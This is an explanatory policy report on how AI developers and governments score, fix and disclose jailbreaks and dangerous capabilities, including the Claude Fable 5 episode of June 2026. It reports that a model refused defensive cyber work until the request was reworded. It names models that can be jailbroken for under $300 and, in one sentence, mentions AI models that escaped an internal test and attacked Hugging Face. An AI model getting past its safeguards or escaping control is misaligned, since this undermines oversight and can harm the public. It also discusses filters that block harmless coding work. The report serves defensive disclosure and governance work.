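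Baselines can move within weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 runs, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. On an internal Anthropic test of one kind of attack, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while two other popular open-weight models never succeeded. CAISI had already reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.3.

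Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that unlocks this skill in Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. Before GLM-5.3 came out, the jailbreak would have given attackers something they could hardly get elsewhere. Afterwards, its capability gain would be much smaller. It probably wouldn't be zero, because running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, which is a reason to want more outside tests before moving the baseline.

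The scale measures what one jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, so a falling score doesn't show that the public is safer. After GLM-5.3's release, for example, the score for a Fable 5 jailbreak would fall even though attackers as a group would be better equipped. Developers should record the date of each score and the tools used for comparison, and reassess old findings when their own models improve, since a jailbreak that unlocked little in one version may unlock much more in the next.

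A moving baseline also helps defenders. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that an ability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice. A developer that kept treating it as dangerous would block security staff from work that attackers could do with any other model.

### Two other sets of axes

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. By November 2026 it had released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cyber jailbreaks. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware calls the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but says it could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. The Forum is testing the framework and taking comments until 21 December, and it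 advises against relying on the ratings before then.

The Forum scores capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from 0 to 3. Gain and scope make up a severity score, the two measures of ease make up a likelihood score, and severity and likelihood together determine a rating from low to critical. A gain score of 3 means the jailbroken model can attack about as well as it could with no safeguards. A scope score of 3 means the technique works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. A deployment score of 3 means a novice can use the technique to run an automated attack with little effort.

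Capability gain also limits how low or high the rest of the rating can go. This should prevent a trivial jailbreak from reaching a high level merely because it is easy and famous, which Anthropic's addition allows. The Forum stresses that a zero for capability gain doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and developers should still deal with it through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings. For example, attackers can already buy a service that floods a website with traffic, so a jailbreak that gets a model to do this gains them nothing unless the model does it better.

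*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes four different axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Ben Hayum, a research assistant there, wrote it for the US government, which had just restricted Fable 5 without an agreed way to measure the risk. Anthropic outlined its own axes a few days later.

| What staff judge | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
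|---|---|---|---|
| How much the output adds to what attackers can do | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request it works on | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| How much work it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Partly diffusion |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| How long it keeps working | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |

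Hayum's most useful addition is depth, which distinguishes between a jailbreak that works for one question and answer, one that works throughout a longer conversation, and one that keeps working while an agent carries out a long task. An attack on a company's network may take dozens of steps, and a safeguard that catches any of them can interrupt it. If a jailbreak has an independent 90% chance of getting past the safeguards at each step, it will complete a 20-step attack uninterrupted only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A jailbreak can also gain depth after someone reports it. According to CNAS, the UK's AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. A developer that scored only the first version would have underestimated the severity of the finding.

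Hayum's universality axis covers more than Anthropic's breadth because it includes jailbreaks that work across unrelated fields. A technique that unlocks both malware and weapons chemistry would get Hayum's top mark, while only the malware would count on the CJS scale. His unlocks axis ranges from low-severity or already available content to abilities that could cause severe harm and are otherwise unavailable, so it also includes a baseline. Hayum doesn't assign numbers or explain how to combine the axes, so two officials could agree on all four and still disagree about the overall severity.

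None of the three proposals has an axis for the product in which the model runs. Kumari, in *Explained*, cites Microsoft's view that a jailbreak's severity depends on its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, more than on the technique. The same jailbreak does less damage in a shop's chatbot than in an agent that controls a company's servers. The model's developer can't see every such product, so companies that build on the model have to adjust the severity rating for their own products. Resilient Cyber doubts that most will, because few adjusted their CVSS scores in this way.

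### Scoring biology and other weapons domains

Anthropic designed CJS for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, and the microbiologist's report involves neither. Her case shows how much the scale would have to change to cover weapons. She needed no technique, so anyone who asked the same question might get the same help, and her report would get the maximum score for both ease of weaponization and discoverability. Breadth is unknown because she stopped after one conversation. The severity rating would therefore depend almost entirely on capability gain, the axis that staff will find hardest to score.

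In cybersecurity, staff can measure much of the gain on a computer. They can check which other models find the flaw in the same code, and run any exploit in a closed environment to see if it works. For biology, they would have to compare the model's answer with a baseline of textbooks, published papers, search engines, rival models and advice from a helpful colleague. Experts may disagree about which of these a realistic attacker would have. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies that most need an answer, calls the choice of baseline an open question in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

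The right comparison also depends on who is asking. CJS gives its highest scores to output that helps experts, because many people can already launch simple cyberattacks. With weapons, a model could do great harm by helping a moderately trained person past a step that used to stop him, even if the output contained nothing new to an expert. The microbiologist can report that the answer went beyond what she could find in the literature, but someone else has to judge how much it would help a less skilled person. A weapons scale should score the gain for novices, trained scientists and specialists separately and use the most dangerous of the three results.

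Reports about physical work are also harder to score, because someone still has to carry out a laboratory procedure, whereas attack code can be ready to use. CSIS points out that safe tests can't fully reproduce an advanced laboratory, and argues that they shouldn't try. Staff can therefore show that an answer is accurate and fills a known gap, but they usually can't show that a person would succeed with it. They should state this limit beside the score and not treat the lack of a real attempt as evidence that the danger is small.

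Few people are qualified to make these judgments, and each additional reviewer is one more person who has seen the hazardous material. Developers can't publish a realistic example of a "critical" biological answer the way Anthropic published Log4Shell as an example. Even asking rival models the same question to check whether the help is already available could produce more hazardous text.

Existing rubrics cover parts of the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers should draw on standards such as BioTIER, which SecureBio uses as a reference when it redacts reports. BioTIER lists what a model should refuse, which helps staff decide whether an answer covers a dangerous subject. To rank two answers on the same subject, staff also need to know how accurate and complete each one is and what it adds beyond the alternatives. Anthropic grades submissions to its biology bounty for detail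 and accuracy, which covers the first of these needs.

Automated scoring is quicker but cruder. 0DIN, a program that pays for jailbreaks, publishes its scoring method in *Jailbreak Evaluation*. One of its tests checks an answer about a biological agent for a weighted set of technical indicators, and an answer that scores at least 70% is eligible for submission. Researchers can check their own results before they submit, which most developers don't allow. But a wrong answer could contain the expected terms and figures, so a specialist would still have to confirm a high score. Publishing the indicators for a test about weapons may also show people what a useful answer should contain.

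A developer without a finished biology rubric could ask two specialists to score each report separately and record both scores. If the scores differ, staff should act on the higher one until someone resolves the disagreement. Unlike a computed CJS level, this early score should be open to revision in either direction, because it may be based on an incomplete transcript and a few hours' reading. If staff could not lower it later, they might hesitate to give a worrying report a high score on the first day.

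### When developers grade their own models

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers decide for themselves how serious a jailbreak is, often using criteria they don't publish. They write that a finding one company rates as top severity might barely attract attention at another. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks, so they have a reason to understate the severity of attacks that succeed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave show that this incentive exists but give no figures for how often developers act on it. Nobody outside the companies can measure its effect while the criteria are unpublished and the findings confidential.

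When outside researchers publish poor results for a model, developers sometimes reply that the results overstate the danger. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that one such report was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. Jailbreaks do vary in severity, but outsiders can't check whether a particular one is minor unless the developer publishes its criteria and explains how it applied them.

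The CJS draft and the Forum's framework partly answer this criticism for cyber risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS, and want other developers to join and the work to be extended to other catastrophic risks. For CBRN weapons, they report that researchers in the bounty programs still submit findings to be judged against a rubric they have never seen.

Other critics object to developers writing the scale. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* accuses Anthropic of trying to set rules for the whole industry, though it agrees with the company that the June jailbreak of Fable 5 was minor at most. Resilient Cyber would rather see the scale maintained by a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards. OWASP is already developing AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's writer is a founding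 member of AIVSS and acknowledges the bias. The founding members also include representatives of Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence without removing it.

#### "Other models can do it too"

A developer can dismiss a finding by showing that rival models give the same help. Anthropic made this argument about the June jailbreak, and its reasoning is sound up to a point. If many public models can find a software flaw, stopping one of them from finding it barely slows attackers and takes a useful tool away from defenders.

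The argument fails when every developer points to the others' models. Suppose one jailbreak makes five companies' models write the same dangerous code, and no model will write it without the jailbreak. If each company counts the other four jailbroken models as tools that attackers already have, all five will score the capability gain as zero and none will feel obliged to act. Yet together they have made available something that nobody had before. 0DIN takes the opposite approach and gives a technique more points when it works on more models and across more vendors.

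Developers could avoid the problem by excluding from the baseline any ability that attackers can get only through the same jailbreak or another that a developer could still fix. An open-weight model would count toward the baseline because nobody can recall the copies. A rival's hosted model would count only if it gives the help to ordinary users and its developer has decided to allow that. All five companies would then find that the jailbreak gives attackers a large gain, and each would have a reason to warn the others.

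#### The low score for a confidential report

Under the CJS draft, a jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability if the researcher posts it online, and keeping it secret helps to give it the lowest score. This makes sense as a measure of current urgency, since a method that thousands of people have read needs a faster response. But it is a poor basis for payment or credit, because it penalises the researcher for behaving well. A low score may also make the developer complacent, even though someone else could find the same technique next week and keep quiet about it.

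The Forum's version looks better on this point because a technique doesn't become harder for others to find when one researcher keeps it secret. According to Tom's Hardware, it gives a jailbreak zero for ease of discovery if finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special equipment.

Outside tests can help estimate how hard it would be for someone else to find a jailbreak. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. If a reported jailbreak for one of the first two models is still secret, that should do little to lower its severity rating, because a newcomer could probably find another one cheaply.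 The models that withstood the tests are not immune. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

A developer could assign every confidential report two severity levels, one for current conditions and one that assumes the technique has leaked. It would use the first to decide which staff must work overnight, and the second to set the reward and the deadline for a fix.

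#### Outside appeal

The independent appeal that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would be easier to run if developers told researchers more than the final severity level. A researcher who learns only that her finding is "medium" has nothing specific to challenge. If she also receives the score for each axis, the baseline tools and the date, she may be able to show that the developer compared her result with a model that can't do the task or tested a weaker version of her technique. The expert hearing the appeal can then focus on that point and may not need to see the whole transcript.

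In the longer term, the two authors want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports from the start. It would use a standard rubric written with input from all the leading developers, and outside specialists would check any output that appears to meet the criteria. Researchers would no longer depend on the company whose reputation is at stake, and a jailbreak would get the same grade regardless of whose model it affected. The clearinghouse would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which would make it a target for thieves.

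Hayum would have two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), reproduce the attack and its variants, test them on models from across the industry and then judge the severity. Depending on the result, the response could range from a patch or identity checks for users to cutting off public access. These agencies have no product to protect, and the NSA may know more than any company about what hostile states can already do. But an agency that can take a model offline may be under pressure to justify doing so, and Hayum's proposal doesn't include a way for a developer or researcher to appeal.

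Any appeal takes time, and a dangerous technique may spread in the meantime. The developer should therefore treat the report as having the higher of the disputed severity levels until the appeal ends. If the lower level proves correct, the developer will have wasted some staff time and perhaps blocked some legitimate requests for a few days.

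## Fixing the problem and notifying other developers and governments

Once a developer has confirmed a report and judged its severity, it can retrain a filter, restrict who may use the model, watch for misuse, withdraw the model or accept the risk. The developer can often restrict access within hours, much faster than it can take some of the other measures, and then lift the restriction when a more precise fix is ready.

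Retraining a classifier is a common response to a bypass. Engineers collect examples of the request that got through, add innocent requests that resemble it, and train the classifier to tell them apart. The classifier will still make mistakes, and the main drawback is that it will refuse some harmless requests. After researchers bypassed Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

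Even a low error rate can inconvenience many people, because nearly all users are innocent. Suppose a model receives a million coding requests a day, of which 100 come from attackers using a known technique. A new filter catches 99 of the 100 but also wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of the other requests. That is about 5,000 harmless requests a day, or roughly 50 for every attack it catches. This may be worth it to protect a power grid, but not to stop people from getting code that any other chatbot would write. Anthropic reduces the inconvenience by telling users when the filter has blocked a request and passing it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

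Restricting access can be quicker than retraining. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* suggests limits on who may use a model, how often, for what purpose and with which abilities. Anthropic already lets the public use Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, but lets only approved partners use Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. A developer could similarly reserve detailed laboratory help for people at verified institutions. But checking identities requires staff and personal data, and the restriction would exclude legitimate users who don't belong to an institution.

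A developer can also keep the model available, look for people using the reported technique and suspend their accounts. This requires keeping records of what customers type. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, a change that carries "real costs" with customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Monitoring works best alongside a filter. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. But dozens of blocked attempts from one account should be easy to notice. Monitoring is weaker against a request for weapons help, because one answer may be enough and suspending the account doesn't take back the answer.

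Withdrawing the model ends all use of the hosted version, both harmful and legitimate. Attackers may then switch to a rival's model that gives the same help. A developer can sometimes avoid a full withdrawal by going back to an earlier version or turning off one feature, such as the ability to run code.

A developer can reasonably accept the risk when the model's help adds very little to what people can already get, or when a fix would harm the public more than the misuse would. The people who bear that risk are mostly outsiders who had no say in the decision, so the developer should record who made it, what evidence they relied on, and what would justify reopening it, such as a new model that does the same task more reliably.

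### When the weights are public

Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer can't change that copy. It can still add filters to its own hosted service, stop offering the download, ask sites such as Hugging Face to remove the model, and try to keep the dangerous ability out of its next model. Companies that rent out computing power can refuse to run the released model, which hinders people who lack suitable hardware.

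The other defences protect the target. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* gives the examples of companies that make DNA to order improving their screening for dangerous sequences, and security firms finding and patching weaknesses in critical infrastructure. These defences can take a long time to build, but they work no matter which model an attacker uses.

According to the proposal, defenders have time to prepare only if attackers don't know that a model has a dangerous capability or can't get hold of such a model. Once the weights are public, the only protection left is that attackers don't know about the capability. A careless announcement would reveal it to them, but DNA companies won't know to prepare unless someone warns them, so the developer has to tell the right people privately.

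### Who needs to know

Other developers need a warning because their models may have the same problem. For a capability report like the microbiologist's, they can begin without her transcript. A notice to a rival company might read:

> On 16 September we confirmed that one of our models can give useful help with a step towards a biological weapon. An outside researcher found this in ordinary use, without a jailbreak. We have restricted such help on our service. This notice leaves out the procedure and the model's answer. Please test your own models with your private biology questions. Our biosecurity lead can brief one specialist at your company by secure call and tell you which area to test first. Please keep this notice within the team that needs it, and tell us whether you find the same ability.

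When reporting a safeguard bypass, the developer also has to share the technique, because other developers can't test their safeguards against a technique they haven't seen. It should send the technique separately from the notice and only to named engineers. Any notice should leave out the finder's name unless she agrees to share it. The developer should also tell her which organisations it has notified, so that she doesn't notify them again.

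Companies that build products on the model need to know what has changed and whether they must update anything. If a model has found a real flaw in someone's software, the software's maker needs an ordinary vulnerability report, whatever the developer decides to do about the model. Governments need to hear about findings that call for action outside the AI industry, such as a warning to hospitals or a change to DNA screening.

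Companies have been slow to share such findings with each other. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* attributes this largely to fear of losing trade secrets and uncertainty over whether antitrust law allows sharing. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) suggest two remedies in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a short version of the same proposal. Congress could protect safety-related sharing, as it did for cyber threats in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, or the Federal Trade Commission could promise not to take action over it.

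### A coordinator for dangerous capabilities

The full proposal would create one place for all these warnings. Joe O'Brien and five co-authors interviewed 66 experts from government, industry and research, and revised the design in response to their criticisms. A report would pass through four stages.

The *finder* may be a developer's employee, a contracted evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher. She sends her evidence to both the developer and a *coordinator*, preferably a US government office with legal protection for people who report to it. The coordinator works out what kind of danger the report describes, forwards the report, and keeps only the information it needs to do this.

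The report would then go to a *working group* for that danger. Separate groups would handle biological weapons, chemical weapons, nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and models that escape control. Each would have a lead agency with relevant expertise and include officials, companies and outside specialists. The group would verify the report and plan a response. If a threat could kill hundreds or thousands of people, the President and the National Security Council would take over coordination.

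The *defenders* carry out the plan. They include government agencies, AI developers, computing providers and DNA manufacturers, and many of them would already belong to the working group.

The microbiologist's report would go to the biological weapons group, so she would not have to find the people who could act on it herself. The Department of Health and Human Services could be a key defender in that group. Government scientists could check the model's answer against what they know about real weapons programs, including classified material that no developer can see. Meanwhile, the developer would restrict the model, and DNA manufacturers would review their screening.

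The proposal gives an example of how an early warning can help defenders. A developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA confirms the result, and over the following months agencies use the model to find weaknesses and have them patched. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect.

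Defenders have a full year in this hypothetical example. They may get less, since GLM-5.3 has already come close to Mythos. Biological threats are harder still to address, because protecting a population against a new pathogen takes longer than patching a server.

The proposal also estimates that a coordinating office with 15 staff and a budget of about $8 million a year would handle 100 to 1,000 reports, which works out at $8,000 to $80,000 each. Most of these would come from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models. The public might send a larger number of less credible reports, a few of which could be important.

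That estimate now looks low for an office that accepts reports from anyone, since curl alone was getting more than one report a day. The proposal would speed up triage by giving known experts and companies an electronic signature that marks their reports as high priority. This would help the office but put the microbiologist behind every established tester, even if her report were more urgent.

The coordinator would use categories tied to actions to decide what needs attention first. CISA already does this for software vulnerabilities, with labels such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act". The categories would still need agreed thresholds. According to the proposal, one official might call a capability "high" if it could be expected to cause 10 deaths, while another might require 1,000.

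Nobody has built this system. When O'Brien and his co-authors wrote, the 2023 executive order required developers to report some test results to the Commerce Department, but that order is no longer in force. In case the government didn't act, Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed an independent coordinator at an organisation such as MITRE or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The institute already runs CERT/CC, which is the closest existing body to such a coordinator.

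### The channels that exist

CERT/CC receives reports through VINCE, a platform that researchers and vendors have used since 2020 to discuss vulnerabilities privately. FLARE-AI connects to VINCE. According to Carnegie Mellon University, when a report arrives this way, specialists can look for the same weakness in other companies' products, involve the affected vendors, and issue a CVE identifier and a public note.

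FLARE-AI can also prepare a report for several organisations at once. It preselects developers, coordinators and incident databases based on the reporter's description, and she chooses which to keep. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in separate forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more. The microbiologist should check the preselected list carefully, since a weapons finding does not belong in a database meant to help the public learn about AI failures.

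CISA also used to receive vulnerability reports through VINCE. On 17 September 2026 it moved to its own platform, VINCE-NT, and told organisations to send new reports there, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026). SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026) quotes the agency as saying the new platform is for vulnerabilities "which may receive a CVE ID". FLARE-AI's developers built their connection to the older VINCE, so a report submitted through FLARE-AI may not reach CISA automatically.

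The Frontier Model Forum gives developers a way to warn each other. In 2024, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found it unclear how much developers would use the Forum to share test results. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Independent researchers can't submit anything under the agreement, and developers outside the Forum may never receive the warnings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for regular sharing of jailbreak data in August 2026, which suggests the agreement had not met that need.

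CAISI, in the US Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute have the right expertise, but they mainly examine models themselves. Both test models before release by arrangement with developers. The British institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, according to CNAS. In 2024 the UK government listed the institute's core functions as testing, research and the exchange of information, and did not mention reports from the public. CNAS has called for a standing intake process at CAISI and the NSA, which implies that the United States had none in June 2026. Researchers can still write to either institute, but neither has promised to reply.

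The US government has a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which President Trump ordered in section 2(d) of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the executive order he signed on 2 June. It is meant to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm them, and help organise and distribute patches. If an AI model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the clearinghouse can deal with that flaw, but the order doesn't ask it to address the model's ability to find more.

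Section 3 of the order does address model capabilities. It sets up classified tests of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. It creates no channel for outsiders to report capabilities they discover after release, and it does not cover biology.

The administration launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. AI and security companies, banks and utilities will use it to coordinate their work, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in vulnerabilities, but announced no route for individual researchers. Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for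 cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said how it would protect sensitive data.

Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes a tool that CISA and the Treasury added in August to identify duplicate reports and help validate them. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Companies also had reason to worry about their legal position. In July, National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned that Congress had authorised the main protections of the 2015 information-sharing law only until 30 September 2026.

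The newest proposal comes from an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which formed on 27 July 2026 after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face. A week after forming, the alliance published a draft called Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Organisations would confidentially report security incidents, agent misbehaviour and near misses, and the alliance would notify those affected and look for safeguards that keep failing. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) lists Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face among the companies that led the drafting. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined by then, so an exchange limited to members would leave out the companies whose agents caused that summer's best-known incidents.

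| Channel | What it handles | Can an outsider submit? | In operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Any flaw or incident in a general-purpose AI system | Yes | As a public demo, delivering to a few organisations in July 2026 |
| CERT/CC, through VINCE | Vulnerabilities, including those in AI systems | Yes | Yes |
| CISA, through VINCE-NT | Vulnerabilities that may receive a CVE identifier | Yes | Since September 2026 |
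| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | No, members only | Signed in March 2025 |
| CAISI | Government testing of models | No standing intake process in June 2026 | Yes, as a tester |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government testing and research | Not among its stated functions in 2024 | Yes, as a tester |
| Gold Eagle | Software vulnerabilities | No route for individuals at launch | Since July 2026 |
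| SAFE | Agent incidents and near misses | Organisations only, under the draft | No, a draft for comment in August 2026 |

None of the organisations that accept reports from the public specialises in biology, so the microbiologist still depends on the developer to involve the government. She can ask the developer which agency it will notify and when. If it refuses or doesn't answer, CERT/CC may at least be able to put her in touch with someone, provided she leaves the dangerous details out of her first message.

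### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way around its cyber safeguards, and their report reached US officials within days, but the government had no settled way to assess it. CNAS mentions similar reports from several other companies.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The company had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

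The government has given few details about its decision. It cited national security, and CNAS quotes the administration as saying that the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS adds that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Officials may have had evidence that they couldn't publish, or they may have judged that an untested risk justified acting before they had checked it.

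Anthropic objected the same evening. It said the directive contained no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a report it believed had prompted the order, and concluded that the model had found a few simple, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent, fair process set out in law.

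By the end of the month, Anthropic had also examined the one case in which Fable 5 wrote attack code. It gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration. The company argued that the technique had bypassed its filters only for requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution.

Anthropic had a great deal to gain from that conclusion, and the Amazon report is not public. Anthropic did show the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and says Anthropic isn't paying her. She told Matteo Wong of The Atlantic, in an interview quoted by Willison (2026), that the researchers had asked Fable 5 to help find and patch bugs. The model refused when the work was described one way and agreed when it was described another way. In her view, this was "the model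 working as intended" for cyberdefence.

Moussouris's reading and the government's are partly compatible. If a model refuses a request but does similar work when someone describes it differently, a safeguard has not been applied consistently, and officials were right to call that a jailbreak. But the failure mattered only if the work was dangerous. Moussouris and Anthropic both say it was ordinary defensive work, and no one has published evidence that it was anything more. However, she saw only what Anthropic gave her and couldn't assess anything the government didn't share.

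The dispute ended through negotiation. On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with the new classifier. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong, but that overall assessment doesn't show how dangerous this one technique was.

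The new classifier interrupts more of ordinary programmers' harmless work in order to block something that Anthropic maintains was also harmless. Accepting this to get the model back may have been sensible for the company. But it sets a poor precedent for security if developers tighten filters in response to whichever finding alarms officials rather than the ones that would help attackers most.

Most of the necessary steps took place. Amazon's researchers found the bypass, officials heard about it, the Commerce Department had the power to act, and Anthropic was able to train a new filter. But they had no agreed procedure for assessing the finding before choosing a response. Nobody had settled who would reproduce the result, who would compare it with other models, what evidence the developer should receive, or how severe a jailbreak had to be before the government took a model offline. Anthropic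 and its partners began drafting their severity scale only afterwards.

A temporary suspension could still have been reasonable while experts checked the report. An agreed procedure would have given the suspension an end date and listed the tests needed to lift it. In O'Brien's scheme, the coordinator would have sent the Amazon report to the cyber working group, with Anthropic as one of the defenders, and the company would have seen the evidence while the group decided what to do.

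Amazon's position also helped its report reach the government within days. By contrast, Barton-Cooper says his email to SpaceXAI about a chemical weapons jailbreak got only an automated reply. Without a common procedure, the response to a report can depend more on who sends it than on what it contains.

### A standing process for the next case

Ben Hayum's proposal for CNAS, published while Fable 5 was still offline, would fill this gap in the US government. CAISI and the NSA would meet model developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. They would also run a permanent intake for jailbreak reports, pass information to other agencies, and authorise public disclosure when it was safe. The response would depend on how severe they judged the jailbreak to be, and could extend beyond the model. For example, if a jailbreak gave many more people the ability to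 attack a certain kind of system, the government could help the owners of those systems strengthen them.

The CNAS proposal would give a report like Amazon's a definite destination. It would be less useful to independent researchers unless the agencies settled what it leaves open. It sets no deadlines and doesn't specify who may submit a report. Because it covers jailbreaks, the agencies could turn away a report of a dangerous capability that someone found without bypassing a safeguard. Some researchers would also avoid the process if they needed official permission to publish.

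*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* points to US reporting rules as possible models for deadlines. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovery, and federal agencies must do so within one hour. A developer could commit to notifying CAISI within 72 hours of confirming a severe finding. CAISI could commit to giving the developer written evidence before recommending a restriction, or within a day if it must act immediately.

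Developers can prepare without waiting for the government. The proposal asks them to write a response plan for each dangerous capability, find contacts at the relevant agencies and rehearse with them. For Fable 5, such a plan might have included a way to limit the model to verified users, which would have let at least some customers keep using it when the directive arrived.

Anthropic has since promised to notify the government when it identifies significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them. It will also join the clearinghouse. These commitments are voluntary, and the promise to notify covers government agencies but not rival developers. A researcher whose technique also works on Gemini or Grok should therefore ask whether Anthropic will warn Google and SpaceXAI or leave that to her.

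## When findings may be published: embargoes and confidentiality agreements

A researcher who has reported a jailbreak to one developer may want to warn Google and SpaceXAI herself if it also works on Gemini or Grok. The terms of the program that took her first report determine whether she can. Researchers who report software flaws normally accept an embargo, keeping the flaw private while the vendor repairs it, and they know roughly when the embargo will end. The biology bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic require confidentiality agreements, and neither company has published an end date for them.

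### The deadlines software uses

CERT/CC still waits 45 days before publishing a flaw, under a rule it adopted in 2000. One early critic, quoted by Government Technology, objected that the wait helped attackers, who didn't need 45 days. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet, and that a shorter limit wouldn't realistically help. The centre publishes earlier if attackers are using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. If a vendor disputes the finding, CERT/CC publishes the vendor's statement too.

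Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to patch a flaw before it publishes the details. From 2021 it also gave users 30 days to install any patch released within that period. Under this *90+30 policy*, if a vendor released a patch on day 47, Project Zero would publish the details on day 77.

Google Project Zero dropped the extra month before publication on 13 November 2026. It now publishes on day 90 whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic shortened its deadlines for flaws that its models find in other companies' software, and the new limits are in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Smaller firms set their own deadlines, as in VulnCheck's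 *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and RCE Security's *Disclosure Policy*.

| Finder or coordinator | Usual limit | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, negotiable | May publish sooner |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | A separate Google policy applies |
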